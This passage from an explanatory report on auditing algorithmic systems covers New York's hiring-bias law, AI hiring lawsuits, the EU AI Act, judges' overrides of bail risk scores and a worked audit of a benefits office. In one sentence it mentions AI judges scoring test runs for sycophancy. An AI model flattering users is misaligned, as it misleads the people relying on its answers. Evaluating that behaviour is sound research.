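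The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to study why it received so few. Wright and colleagues say that the law gives the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative, while Timko and Schmidt say that the law permits proactive enforcement but that the agency rarely used it.

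The city's position changed in 2026. Mayor Zohran Mamdani appointed Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to run the agency, and Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) advised companies to reassess their compliance. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that, at the time of an October council hearing, Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. By November the agency had more money and staff and a new research division, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) listed algorithmic decision-making among the agency's early priorities. The main test of the new approach will be whether the agency asks employers without a published audit why they consider themselves exempt.

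### A better formula or a better law

The law's metric is one problem and its coverage and enforcement are another, and fixing one would not fix the other. If every covered employer published an honest audit, the public would learn about many more tools, but the scoring tool in the example above would still get a ratio of 1.0 while the employer interviewed 20% of one group and 6% of the other. If the law instead required a ratio at each employer's real cut-off for each job, the 373 employers in Wright and colleagues' sample that had published no audit could still have published none.

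Coverage looks more urgent than the flaws in the ratio. Researchers can criticise a flawed ratio if it is published, as Filippi and Gerchick did, but nobody can examine an audit that an employer keeps private. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public register. The register would be more useful if employers that consider their software exempt also had to file a short explanation, so that the agency could check a sample.

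Even if both problems were solved, a low ratio would not have to lead to any consequences. A pass mark would change that, but it would also give employers a stronger reason to hide or manipulate the ratio, so better checks on the data would have to come first.

Wright and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. The law was meant to help applicants avoid biased tools and to push employers towards fairer ones. The students, who had training, clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average and often found nothing, so few applicants can have made an informed choice. One employer said it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York. Whether its applicants there are better off depends on how fairly its recruiters decide without the tools.

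### Lawsuits as federal enforcement retreats

Published ratios were also supposed to matter because the EEOC might act on them, but that has become much less likely. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which tells federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion against the federal guidelines and the EEOC's move to withdraw parts of them go further.

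Disparate impact remains in the text of Title VII, however, and a Justice Department opinion doesn't bind the courts, so applicants can still sue. Some states are also moving in the opposite direction from the federal government. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes increasingly complex rules for employers that screen candidates with AI.

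The most closely watched case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after companies that used its products rejected him more than 100 times. He alleged discrimination by race, age and disability; New York's audits don't cover age or disability. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports that the judge has ruled that Workday can be treated as an employer under federal discrimination law, because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do themselves. In June 2026 the judge was considering whether Workday could also be liable under California law. In October, Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, still described vendors' liability under state law as an open question.

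The ruling lets the claims proceed but doesn't decide whether the software discriminated. If it stands, it could fill a gap in New York's law, which places its duties on employers even though vendors usually build the models and hold the data. Employers would still face legal risk. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers who studied the pymetrics data, told Dunham that the legal risk lies with the hiring firm.

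A second case, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, tests whether an AI score counts as a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which gives people the right to see and dispute reports about themselves. Applicants with those rights could challenge errors in their own files that a group ratio would not show.

### Europe's assessments without a fixed metric

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes recruitment software as high-risk. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks for as long as the system is in use, but the Act doesn't prescribe an impact ratio. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and revise the analysis using what it learns after the sale. The provider must also show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it and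 again after any substantial modification. Cen and Alur count this procedure as a form of audit.

This covers far more than New York's ratios. A provider would have to consider age and disability if the software could harm people on those grounds, and would have to design the system so that people can oversee it. But the provider chooses the metrics and thresholds, which gives it more freedom to pick favourable ones. Providers of recruitment software can also generally carry out the conformity assessment themselves, whereas New York at least requires an independent auditor.

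Article 27 also requires some organisations that use high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment. They must describe how they will use the system, who could be harmed and how, who will oversee its use, and how they will handle complaints. The duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Barcelona's employment agency would probably have to do an assessment. A private company that screens its own applicants generally would not, so the employers at the centre of the New York dispute would be exempt from the part of the Act most concerned with how people use the software.

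The Act has no enforcement record on this yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

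## Whether human judgement is a better guide than a measure

New York's law and the EU's AI Act both rely on human judgement at some point, but the term covers different tasks. A judge decides whether to release a defendant. Citizens or legislators decide what fairness requires, such as how many needless detentions are acceptable. An auditor decides what a set of interviews, records and ratios shows about an organisation. Someone can be bad at one of these tasks and good at another, so evidence about judges' predictions doesn't settle whether auditors read documents reliably.

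### Judges who can overrule a score

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites rulings by the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin that accepted risk scores in sentencing because judges remain free to decide how much weight to give them. This reasoning works only if judges can tell when a score is wrong.

Human judgement is difficult to compare with a measure, because nobody observes what a jailed defendant would have done if released. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment scored defendants using their age and criminal history, and a formula turned the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The researchers had recommendations for all 1,891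 cases but showed them to the judge in only about half, chosen at random.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge would have agreed with the tool in about 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation. An auditor who had only the last column would miss this and might conclude that the judge followed the tool three-quarters of the time. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions detectably more accurate, for white or non-white defendants. Following it every time would have led to worse decisions, mainly because more people would have faced cash bail needlessly. These results come from interim data.

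Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about judges. They studied 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations.

Lenient judges release more high-risk defendants than strict ones do, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They compared a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, with a rule that released the 80% with the lowest scores. Because the court assigned cases almost at random, judges saw similar defendants. The most lenient judges released nearly everyone, and the researchers used those defendants' records to estimate how people jailed by stricter judges would have behaved if released.

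About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. On average, the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. An estimated 69% of judges (standard error 14 percentage points) did worse than releasing people at random.

The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on the algorithm's inputs. They differed in what they considered beyond those inputs. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. Weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of someone accused of a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other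 defendants fell by about 12 percentage points, according to a chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the Dane County cases where the judge didn't see the recommendation, the tool recommended cash bail 36.5% of the time and the judge imposed it 25.2% of the time. A stricter rule will produce more needless bail even if it ranks defendants well. Angelova and colleagues held strictness constant and compared only the ranking. The studies also involved different tools, courts and judges.

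Which system is better can therefore depend on how bad each error is. If the aim is to prevent missed court dates, Ben-Michael and colleagues find that the judge does better than the tool if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as failing to impose bail on someone who then misses court. If the aim is to prevent violent crime, the judge does better if needless bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as failing to impose bail on someone who then commits a violent crime.

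Simulations suggest that a good algorithm could improve on judges' decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that following one could cut the jail population by 42% without increasing missed court dates, because judges give too much weight to the current charge and too little to the person's record. Tools in actual use have had smaller effects. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research and find mixed results on whether people or algorithms predict better, and at most modest effects when judges receive scores. They also find no evidence that judges defer too much to the scores. In Virginia, judges changed their sentencing when a risk tool was introduced but later relied on it less, as *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) also notes.

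### Whether departures differ by race

In several places, judges' overrides of an algorithm have widened racial disparities. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that departures from Virginia's tool tended to lengthen Black defendants' sentences. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) cites two studies in which judges' overrides more often favoured white defendants. But overrides can also reduce a disparity. In one mid-Atlantic city, about a third of judges produced a smaller racial gap than the algorithm among defendants equally likely to miss court or be rearrested, and the judges who predicted these outcomes better also tended to be fairer.

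Kentucky shows how a gap can arise even if no judge treats two defendants differently. In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges could already see the risk levels before then. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that, shortly before the law, these defendants made up 90% of cases and judges released only 32% of them without money bail. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants just below the high-risk cutoff.

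In Albright's 2024 version of the paper, Black defendants benefited less than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to respond to the recommendation. Suppose one judge follows 60% of lenient recommendations and hears 80 white and 20 Black defendants, while another follows 20% and hears 20 white and 80 Black defendants. Each judge treats both groups alike, but 52% of the white defendants and 28% of the Black defendants get lenient bail. An auditor who examined each judge separately would find no disparity, and would have to compare the judges to explain the 24-point gap.

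### What members of the public notice

A judge who predicts badly might still have sound views on how much a needless detention matters, a question that rearrest records cannot settle. In studies of credit and welfare decisions, the people affected disagreed about such questions.

In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public to audit 13 government AI systems, such as one that allocates housing funds and one that looks for immigration fraud. They recruited them through the paid survey platform Prolific. The paper gives 110 as the number of participants but describes the backgrounds of 130, of whom 65% were women and about half had at least 16 years of education. Participants passed a short test on AI bias, then each assessed up to three systems from written descriptions.

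The study was mainly quantitative, so participants' reasons appear mostly as agreement or disagreement with prepared statements. Nearly three-quarters (73.6%) rejected the idea that AI should use only objective data to ensure fairness, and 79.1% wanted systems to take people's backgrounds into account to address past inequalities. Although 90% agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, 49.5% agreed that algorithms should focus only on their main goals and not consider those things. If the same people answered both questions, at least 39% agreed with two contradictory statements. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the phrase "main goals" was unclear.

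Participants also chose from a list the groups each system might harm. In 81.5% of cases they picked at least one group the researchers had identified in advance, but on average they picked only about half of the expected groups. They picked race and national origin at least 86% of the time when the researchers expected them, compared with 50% for gender, 43% for age and 29% for parental status. They also picked groups the researchers had not listed for any system, including gay people and veterans. Those picks may be mistakes, or the researchers' list may have been too short.

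The participants' risk ratings raise the same problem.

| System | Researchers' severity rating (1–5) | Participants' average risk rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration fraud detection | 5 | 4.34 |
| Evaluation of teaching materials | 1 | 4.00 |
| Allocation of housing funds | 5 | 3.86 |
| Coordination of solar and wind power | 2 | 3.13 |

Jackson and colleagues conclude that lay auditors can tell high-risk systems from low-risk ones, because participants' ratings rose with severity. But the ratings rose by only 0.14 points for each point of severity, or 0.56 points from the least to the most severe. Participants also rated the teaching-materials system above the housing one, while the researchers had ranked them the other way round. Participants may have known less than the researchers, or cared more about schools.

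The study's participants did not necessarily have a stake in the systems and did not test them. They had also seen a worked example by a fictional social worker concerned with housing and jobs, which may have prompted them to think about inequality. The results are therefore better evidence that the public can raise relevant concerns than that it can find all of them.

About 37% of the variation in risk ratings came from some participants consistently giving higher ratings than others. Jackson and colleagues see this as a sign of stable personal views. It also means that an audit's result depends partly on whom the commissioner asks.

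### Whether two auditors would agree

Researchers have rarely tested whether professional auditors reach the same verdict when given the same evidence about fairness. Telukunta and Nadendla (2021), in *Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions*, say that trained auditors are known to disagree, but their own contribution is a mathematical proof. It shows that if an auditor treats similar people similarly, a system that stays close to the auditor's judgements does too, within a looser limit. For example, if an auditor scores similar loan applicants within 5 points of each other, and the system's scores stay within 3 points of the auditor's, then the system scores similar applicants within 3 + 5 + 3 = 11 points of each other. A biased auditor can therefore approve a system because it is biased in the same way.

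The closest evidence on how often auditors agree comes from related tasks. Raw agreement can mislead, because two auditors who each passed 90% of systems at random would agree on 82% of them. Researchers therefore use statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors used the same rubric to score 30 AI security controls from 0 to 3. They gave identical scores to 18 controls and differed by more than one point on only one. Their kappa was 0.58, or 0.73 when larger disagreements were weighted more heavily. They tended to disagree when documents described a practice but nothing in the files showed that the organisation enforced it. Auditors of whole institutions routinely have to judge that kind of evidence.

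Agreement was higher in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), where pairs of volunteers rating reporting on AI models' social impacts gave the same rating in 85.4% of 390 comparisons. But judging what a report covers is easier than judging whether a company's conduct is acceptable. Automated assessors disagree too. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), three AI judges scored the same test runs for behaviour such as sycophancy, and their agreement ranged from 0.63 to 0.75 on a similar scale.

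The lack of direct evidence on whether auditors would agree weakens the case for qualitative audits. One auditor might interview caseworkers and conclude that they feel free to overrule a score, while another might conclude from the same interviews that they don't. Someone reading only the first auditor's report can't tell how much of the finding comes from the office and how much from the auditor. Common practice doesn't provide the missing evidence. For example, *QB4AIRA* (2023) describes ethical-risk assessments of eight AI projects in which each session had only one assessor, so there was no second assessment to compare.

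Two auditors who apply different ideas of fairness should reach different verdicts, but they should still agree on facts, such as whether a caseworker can overrule the score without a manager's permission. A useful study would measure agreement on facts and on verdicts separately.

### The objection to discretion, and the reply

A defender of metrics can cite much of this evidence. Individual judges' release rates in the mid-Atlantic city ranged from just over 70% to more than 95%, although the court assigned cases almost at random, so a defendant's freedom depended partly on who was on duty. Many judges made poor use of what they knew, and some gave weight to race. Auditors may be no more consistent, and the company being audited often chooses and pays them. If three auditors each have an independent 30% chance of passing a borderline system, a company that can try all three has a 66% chance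 of getting at least one pass. New York's auditors have described clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, so a company could easily discard the failed audits.

The reply is that choosing a metric also takes discretion, which is harder to see. Albright points out that the same risk prediction can support many different recommendations. Kentucky's scale ran from 0 to 24, and the law made the same recommendation for everyone who scored 13 or less. Judges saw only the label "low", "moderate" or "high". Whoever set the cutoff made a decision about thousands of defendants, but in court that decision looked like a fact about each defendant.

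Metrics also depend on judgement, but that doesn't show that a metric is as unreliable as a judge. A cutoff applies to everyone in the same way, and once it is public, people can challenge it for all defendants at once. Judges can consider facts that the formula leaves out, but they differ in how they use that discretion. The case for allowing discretion is stronger where someone has checked that the judges' decisions improve on the formula.

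### Safeguards, and whether they work

Kentucky's reform also required judges to explain any departure from the default of no money bail, according to *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, a set of slides on the reform. Lenient decisions increased after the law, but this requirement was introduced together with the recommendation, so the study can't show how much the requirement contributed. Requiring reasons only for departures discourages good departures as well as bad ones. Requiring them for a random sample of all decisions, including those that follow the score, would put less pressure on judges to agree with it.

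There is better evidence for using several assessors, though it comes from medicine. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), reliability was between 0.53 and 0.57 for a single rater and between 0.69 and 0.73 for the average of two. With a single-rater reliability of 0.57, the standard formula for averaging predicts about 0.84 for four raters. The main result also held when the researchers left out each rater in turn, and audit teams could test their verdicts the same way. Averaging reduces random differences between assessors but not a bias they share, so four auditors who all depend on the same client may make the same mistake.

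To reduce that dependence, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) proposes giving early access to auditors the developer did not select. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that audit reports disclose who the auditors are, how they were chosen and whether the company has paid them before. No trial has tested either proposal.

Track records could also help. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the two halves correlated at 0.64 after they allowed for chance. This suggests that skill persists, but the researchers warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to show how well any one judge performs. A court that wanted to give its better judges more freedom would need more evidence on each judge. Auditors would be even harder to assess, because they seldom find out whether their verdicts were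 right. Telukunta and Nadendla propose estimating auditors' biases from their judgements, but someone would first have to decide what an unbiased judgement looks like.

Recording dissent has the least evidence behind it, but it takes little effort. In the security study, the ambiguous controls received the lower of the two scores. This rule is cautious, but a report that gave only the final scores would hide that the assessors disagreed about 12 of the 30 controls. If the report gave both scores and each assessor's reasons, readers could see which findings depended on who made them.

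## How auditors can combine measures with judgement

Companies, audit firms and researchers have already tried several methods of making judgements that other people can check. Most of what they have published describes how the work went, and none of it measures whether an audit made anyone's treatment fairer.

### Making a principle checkable

A promise to treat people fairly is too vague to audit. In 2020 the drug company AstraZeneca published five principles for its use of data and AI, then wrote a compliance document that broke each one into more concrete statements. Under "fair", for example, the company undertook to use robust, inclusive datasets and to treat people equitably in the design, process and outcomes of its AI systems. In late 2021 it hired an outside firm to check whether its staff were keeping to the principles. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance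 through ethics-based auditing*, describe the audit after observing the company for 12 months and interviewing 18 people. (Wu credits the auditor with the statements, but by this account the company wrote them, so it also chose the standard for its own audit.)

The auditors reviewed the company's overall rules for AI and then looked closely at selected projects. They read documents and questioned managers and developers, but they didn't test any code, data or model outputs. One employee couldn't see what the exercise had to do with AI. The auditors asked open questions instead of using a yes/no checklist. The most productive discussions were about what evidence would show that a system was fair.

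Deciding what to audit was difficult. One manager insisted that their team did standard statistics and no AI. The company used examples instead of relying on a definition to set the scope of its AI rules, which cover an automated test that assigns patients to groups in a clinical trial but not an ordinary statistical test during data analysis. As a result, the company had no full inventory of its AI systems. The auditors depended on the business to pick the projects for close study, so a manager could have left out a troubling one.

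The case shows that a large company can complete such an audit, but not that the audit improved any system. Mökander and Floridi chose to describe the process rather than measure its effects. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate. One benefit the two researchers report is that the prospect of the audit prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams before it began. Even then, staff in parts of the company had not heard of the compliance document.

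A criterion audit gives the client less control over the standard. The auditor publishes a list of conditions, each worded so that evidence can show whether the system meets it. Lam and colleagues use this method under New York's hiring law.

1. The auditor finds out how the tool works and how the client uses it.
2. The client submits evidence for each criterion.
3. The auditor checks that the evidence is genuine, for instance by watching staff repeat a calculation.
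4. The auditor publishes a report that gives the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion.
5. A certificate records the outcome.

Lam and colleagues' criteria go further than the ratios that New York requires. The client must have carried out a risk assessment and have someone who is responsible for unequal effects and has real influence over changes to the product. Auditors can also use what they learn in one part of the audit to guide another. If the risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results, the auditor should check whether the impact ratio takes page order into account, because a tool could "select" two groups at equal rates and put most of one group on page two.

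Lam and colleagues work for a firm that sells these audits, and they haven't compared the method with any other. They also admit that a company could study the published criteria and learn how to game them.

### Finding harms that nobody listed

Fixed criteria catch only the problems that someone has already thought of. Auditors can look for others with the ethical matrix, which the bioethicist Ben Mepham devised in the 1990s to assess food technologies and which Cathy O'Neil and Hanna Gunn later adapted to algorithms. It is a table with a column for each concern and a row for each stakeholder, meaning anyone who builds, uses, oversees or is affected by the system. In each cell, auditors consider how that stakeholder sees that concern. The matrix makes it obvious when nobody has thought about a group, but it can't settle how much weight each cell deserves.

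*Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, adapted from safety engineering, for examining a decision from start to finish. Analysts diagram the process, search each step for ways it could treat someone unfairly, rate the impact and likelihood of each hazard, and propose a remedy. A high-impact hazard counts as a medium risk if it would arise only in exceptional circumstances, and as a critical risk if it is built into the rules.

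The researchers first presented the method to two focus groups, 12 academics in all, using an invented hiring process. Participants found the method clear and liked that it covered people as well as software, but they thought the ratings of impact and likelihood were subjective. One asked how analysts would detect biases they didn't know about.

Two analysts then applied the method to real recruitment at a manufacturer with about 2,000 staff and a university school with about 150. Only four of the 29 hazards they identified involved AI, which isn't surprising because both organisations relied on people to choose candidates. The others included job descriptions written to suit a favoured candidate and tired reviewers. An audit of the software alone would have missed most of the hazards.

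The analysts searched separately before comparing notes, so the study also provides some rare evidence on whether two people examining the same organisation find the same problems.

| | Manufacturer | University school |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards that both analysts found | 7 | 6 |
| Hazards that only one found | 8 | 8 |
| Total they kept after discussion | 15 | 14 |

At the manufacturer, one analyst found nine hazards and the other found 13, with seven in common. Working alone, the first would have missed at least six hazards and the second at least two. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of the total, including hazards both missed, by a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations from two catches. The second analyst found seven of the first one's nine hazards, or 78%. If the second analyst's 13 are also 78% of all the hazards, the total is about 17. The school's figures (nine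 and 11, with six in common) also give about 17. The real totals are probably higher, because both analysts will tend to notice the obvious hazards.

Staff then corrected some of the findings. The school's managers rejected one hazard because someone already had the responsibility that the analysts thought was missing, and they pointed to informal personnel arrangements that the diagram had left out. The manufacturer's representative agreed that a CV's layout could sway reviewers but refused to introduce a standard form because she found it too impersonal. Broccia and colleagues didn't consult any job candidates, and nobody has tested whether the proposed remedies make hiring fairer.

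Wu's ethnographic audit trail, a running record of developers' work, is meant to preserve some choices that are no longer visible by the time an auditor arrives. Wu observed an AI lab at a Swiss-Maltese foundation while it was building a system to summarise diplomatic conferences. A linguist taught the developers to see a session as questions and answers, and a debater taught them to break each answer into key points and supporting facts. This advice shaped what the summaries would include.

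The lab's manager also worried that the system's chatbot might mistake a politician's personal view for a country's official position. He treated this as a performance problem and never called it an ethical one, so an auditor who searched the lab's files for discussions of ethics could have missed it. Wu proposed the trails based on this one lab and has not tested them in an audit. With less effort, developers could record the options they rejected and why, although they might make their decisions look more orderly than they were.

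### How common such audits are

Two reviews suggest that audits of this breadth are unusual. Birhane and colleagues added a category for ecosystem audits, which examine the communities and settings around a system, only once they began sorting their 341 studies published from 2018 to 2022. Their search focused on computing conferences and left out economics and sociology, where studies of institutions may be more common.

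Davis and colleagues' review of audits beyond the model covers 58 documents, about 2% of the 2,791 left after they removed duplicates and retracted papers. Only four of the 58 assess whether anyone has clear authority to oversee the system or overrule it. The 58 documents examine 33 qualities in total, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard. The search ended in November 2024, so it misses two years of work in a growing field.

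### A procedure in nine steps

The methods above cover different parts of an audit, and an auditor can join them into one procedure.

1. State what the system is for, and ask whether the organisation could do without AI.
2. Set the boundary of the audit and publish it.
3. Ask the people affected what could go wrong.
4. Choose measures and limits, and write down the reasons before seeing any results.
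5. Disaggregate the results by group and by stage.
6. Interview people and read the documents.
7. Resolve conflicts in the evidence.
8. Report the findings, including what the audit did not examine.
9. Keep monitoring after release.

Suppose a city's benefits office receives 10,000 claims a year and uses a tool to flag suspicious ones. The office suspends payment on a flagged claim until an investigator has checked it. The city council wants to know whether this is fair to claimants born abroad.

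The council's audit committee hires the auditor, because the benefits office has an interest in a lenient one. Lam and colleagues warn of "opinion shopping", in which a client looks for the auditor most likely to approve. The committee therefore agrees to publish the report whatever its findings, and to disclose any other auditor it has approached. These terms make it harder to hide a bad result, but they don't make the auditor fully independent, since the council may also prefer a favourable report.

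### Purpose, boundary and harms

The office says the tool is meant to prevent overpayments. Its records show that half of all overpayments began when someone reported a pay rise late. A text message reminding people to report changes might prevent many of these without scoring anyone, but the office has never tried it. The auditor can't say whether reminders would work well enough to replace the tool, but can report that the office adopted it without testing an obvious alternative. This leaves the policy decision with the council.

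An audit should include whatever could make its claim false, so this audit covers the tool, the suspensions, the investigations and the appeals. It leaves out the eligibility rules and people who never apply. The auditor publishes this plan two weeks before starting. A claimants' group asks the auditor to add the letters that announce a suspension, and the auditor agrees.

The auditor then fills in an ethical matrix with claimants, caseworkers and council members. This is part of it.

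| | Mistakes | Money and time | A way to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | The tool flags an honest claim | Rent is due during a suspension | Who can restart payments, and how soon? |
| Caseworkers | They have to defend a flag they can't explain | Complaints take up their day | Can they overrule a flag? |
| Taxpayers | The tool misses overpayments | Investigators find nothing wrong | Does anyone publish the results? |

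### The metric passes

Claimants fear a needless suspension most, so the auditor measures the share of all claimants in each group whom the tool wrongly flags. The office can count these people because its investigators eventually clear them. The auditor also writes down the measure's weaknesses, which are that it leaves out overpayments the tool misses and counts a flag as correct if an investigator wrongly rules against the claimant.

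The committee decides in advance that the gap between the groups must be no more than 1.5 percentage points. The whole 95% confidence interval must lie within that limit, so the burden of proof is on the office.

| | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 300 | 212 |
| Share wrongly flagged | 5.0% | 5.3% |

The gap is 0.3 points, with an interval from −0.6 to 1.2, so the tool passes. The auditor repeats the calculation by sex, age and type of benefit and finds no gap above 1.5 points. The intervals for the smallest groups are too wide to rule out a larger gap, and the auditor notes this in the report. An audit of the tool alone could stop here.

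### What the interviews reveal

The auditor picks 20 wrongly flagged people at random from the office's records, to avoid relying on the office's selection in the way AstraZeneca's auditors relied on the company's. Fourteen had tried to object to the suspension, and all had failed. The online appeal form requires a decision number, but the office's manual classes a suspended claim as "pending", so it has no decision and no number. People whose payments have stopped can't appeal until the investigation ends, and by then a wrongly flagged person has nothing left to appeal against.

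Eight caseworkers confirm that they can't lift a suspension. The auditor tries the form with one claimant's permission, and it rejects the claim. The appeals log contains no complaints about suspensions because the form accepts none.

Several interviewees born abroad had waited for documents from overseas registries, which suggests also measuring how long wrongly flagged people go without payment. The office's records show an average of four weeks for people born in the country and nine weeks for those born abroad. For every 1,000 claimants in each group, that makes 50 × 4 = 200 lost weeks in the first group and 53 × 9 = 477 in the second. The tool wrongly flags the two groups at almost the same rate, but people born abroad lose more than twice as many weeks of payment. The auditor should say in the report that they thought of this measure only after seeing some of the evidence, and the next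 audit should test it on new claims.

The usual objection to this kind of work is its cost. AstraZeneca's audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, though it included no technical tests, and the company already had about four full-time staff introducing its AI rules. But AstraZeneca employs more than 76,000 people, and the audit covered its overall governance as well as particular projects. If each of the 28 interviews in the benefits audit takes five hours, including preparation and notes, the total is 140 hours. The interviews are about suspensions that deprived honest claimants of 3,108 weeks of payments in a year.

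An auditor with a smaller budget could still learn a lot from ten interviews. If a problem affects one in five wrongly flagged people, ten random interviews with people in this group have an 89% chance of including at least one person affected. If it affects one in 50, the chance is only 18%, so auditors need complaints and case records to find rarer harms.

Much of what people say in interviews can't be compared between cities, but some questions have the same meaning everywhere, such as whether a suspended claimant can appeal and how many days a reply takes. Auditors could ask these in every city and keep the rest of the interview open. Mökander and Floridi recommend a similar division within companies, with uniform procedures for checking compliance and local ones for exploring risks. At AstraZeneca, research staff tended to think of risks to patients, while commercial staff thought of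 financial and contractual risks, so one set of open questions would not have suited both.

### When the evidence conflicts

Caseworkers tell the auditor that the suspension letter explains how to object, but claimants say it doesn't. Because they disagree about a fact, the auditor reads the letters. The letters direct people to the form that rejects them, which explains why both sides believed they were right.

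The office and the claimants also disagree about whether payments should continue during an investigation. Continuing them would spare honest claimants hardship but lose some money to incorrect claims. No document can settle this disagreement, so the auditor estimates both effects and leaves the decision to the council, which is accountable to voters.

The good metric and the bad interview findings don't contradict each other, because the tool can flag both groups equally while nobody in either group can appeal. Averaging them would be a mistake. If a scorecard gave 11 criteria 95 points each and the appeals criterion zero, the overall score would still be 87. The auditor should instead treat a working appeal as a minimum requirement, so that no other result can make up for the lack of one. On Broccia and colleagues' scale, a high-impact hazard built into the rules is critical. Two members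 of the audit team rate the hazard separately, and the report gives both ratings.

### How to word the opinion

Financial auditors have four standard opinions. An unqualified opinion approves the accounts, a qualified one approves them with stated exceptions, an adverse one rejects them, and a disclaimer means the auditor could not reach an opinion. Lam and colleagues point out that AI auditing has no widely accepted equivalent, and worry that readers won't know how to interpret a bare pass or fail. An auditor can avoid this by giving a result for each criterion and explaining how the results lead to the overall opinion. For the benefits office, the results and opinion might read as follows.

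> The auditor examined how the benefits office flags, suspends and investigates claims, and how claimants can object, using one year of records and 28 interviews. The system met the requirement for equal flagging. The tool wrongly flagged 5.0% of claimants born in the country and 5.3% of those born abroad, a gap within the limit of 1.5 percentage points that the committee set in advance. The system did not meet the requirement for appeals, because claimants cannot challenge a suspension while it is in force and caseworkers cannot lift one. The auditor gives no opinion on the training data because the vendor refused access. The overall opinion is adverse, because equal flagging does not make up for the lack of an appeal. Honest claimants born abroad also lost more than twice as many weeks of payment per person as others, a finding that the next audit should test. The audit did not cover the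 eligibility rules, people who never applied, or incorrect claims that the tool failed to flag.

The office or the vendor could mislead people by saying "The tool passed an independent bias audit", because that accurately describes only one line of this opinion. The committee can reduce that risk by requiring both to quote the overall opinion whenever they mention the audit.

The missing training data is a common problem. At AstraZeneca, neither the company nor its auditors could fully see the data that outside suppliers had used, and one employee reported asking for it without success. Davis and colleagues argue that trade secrets needn't prevent access, because regulators in an international programme for auditing medical devices get full access to the systems they inspect. The city has less power than a regulator, but it can make access a condition of renewing the vendor's contract. Until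 the auditors have access, an explicit "no opinion" is better than silence, which readers could mistake for approval.

### After the audit

Suppose the office starts giving every suspension a decision number and lets senior caseworkers restart payments. The auditor returns after six months and checks whether this works by measuring how many people appeal, how long they wait and how often they succeed. The office also recalculates the flagging gap every quarter and orders a new audit if the vendor replaces the model.

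Frequent checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If each quarterly test has a 5% chance of one, a faultless tool has about a 46% chance of triggering at least one over three years. The office could use a method designed for repeated testing, such as testing by betting, or treat a single alarm as a reason to collect more data.

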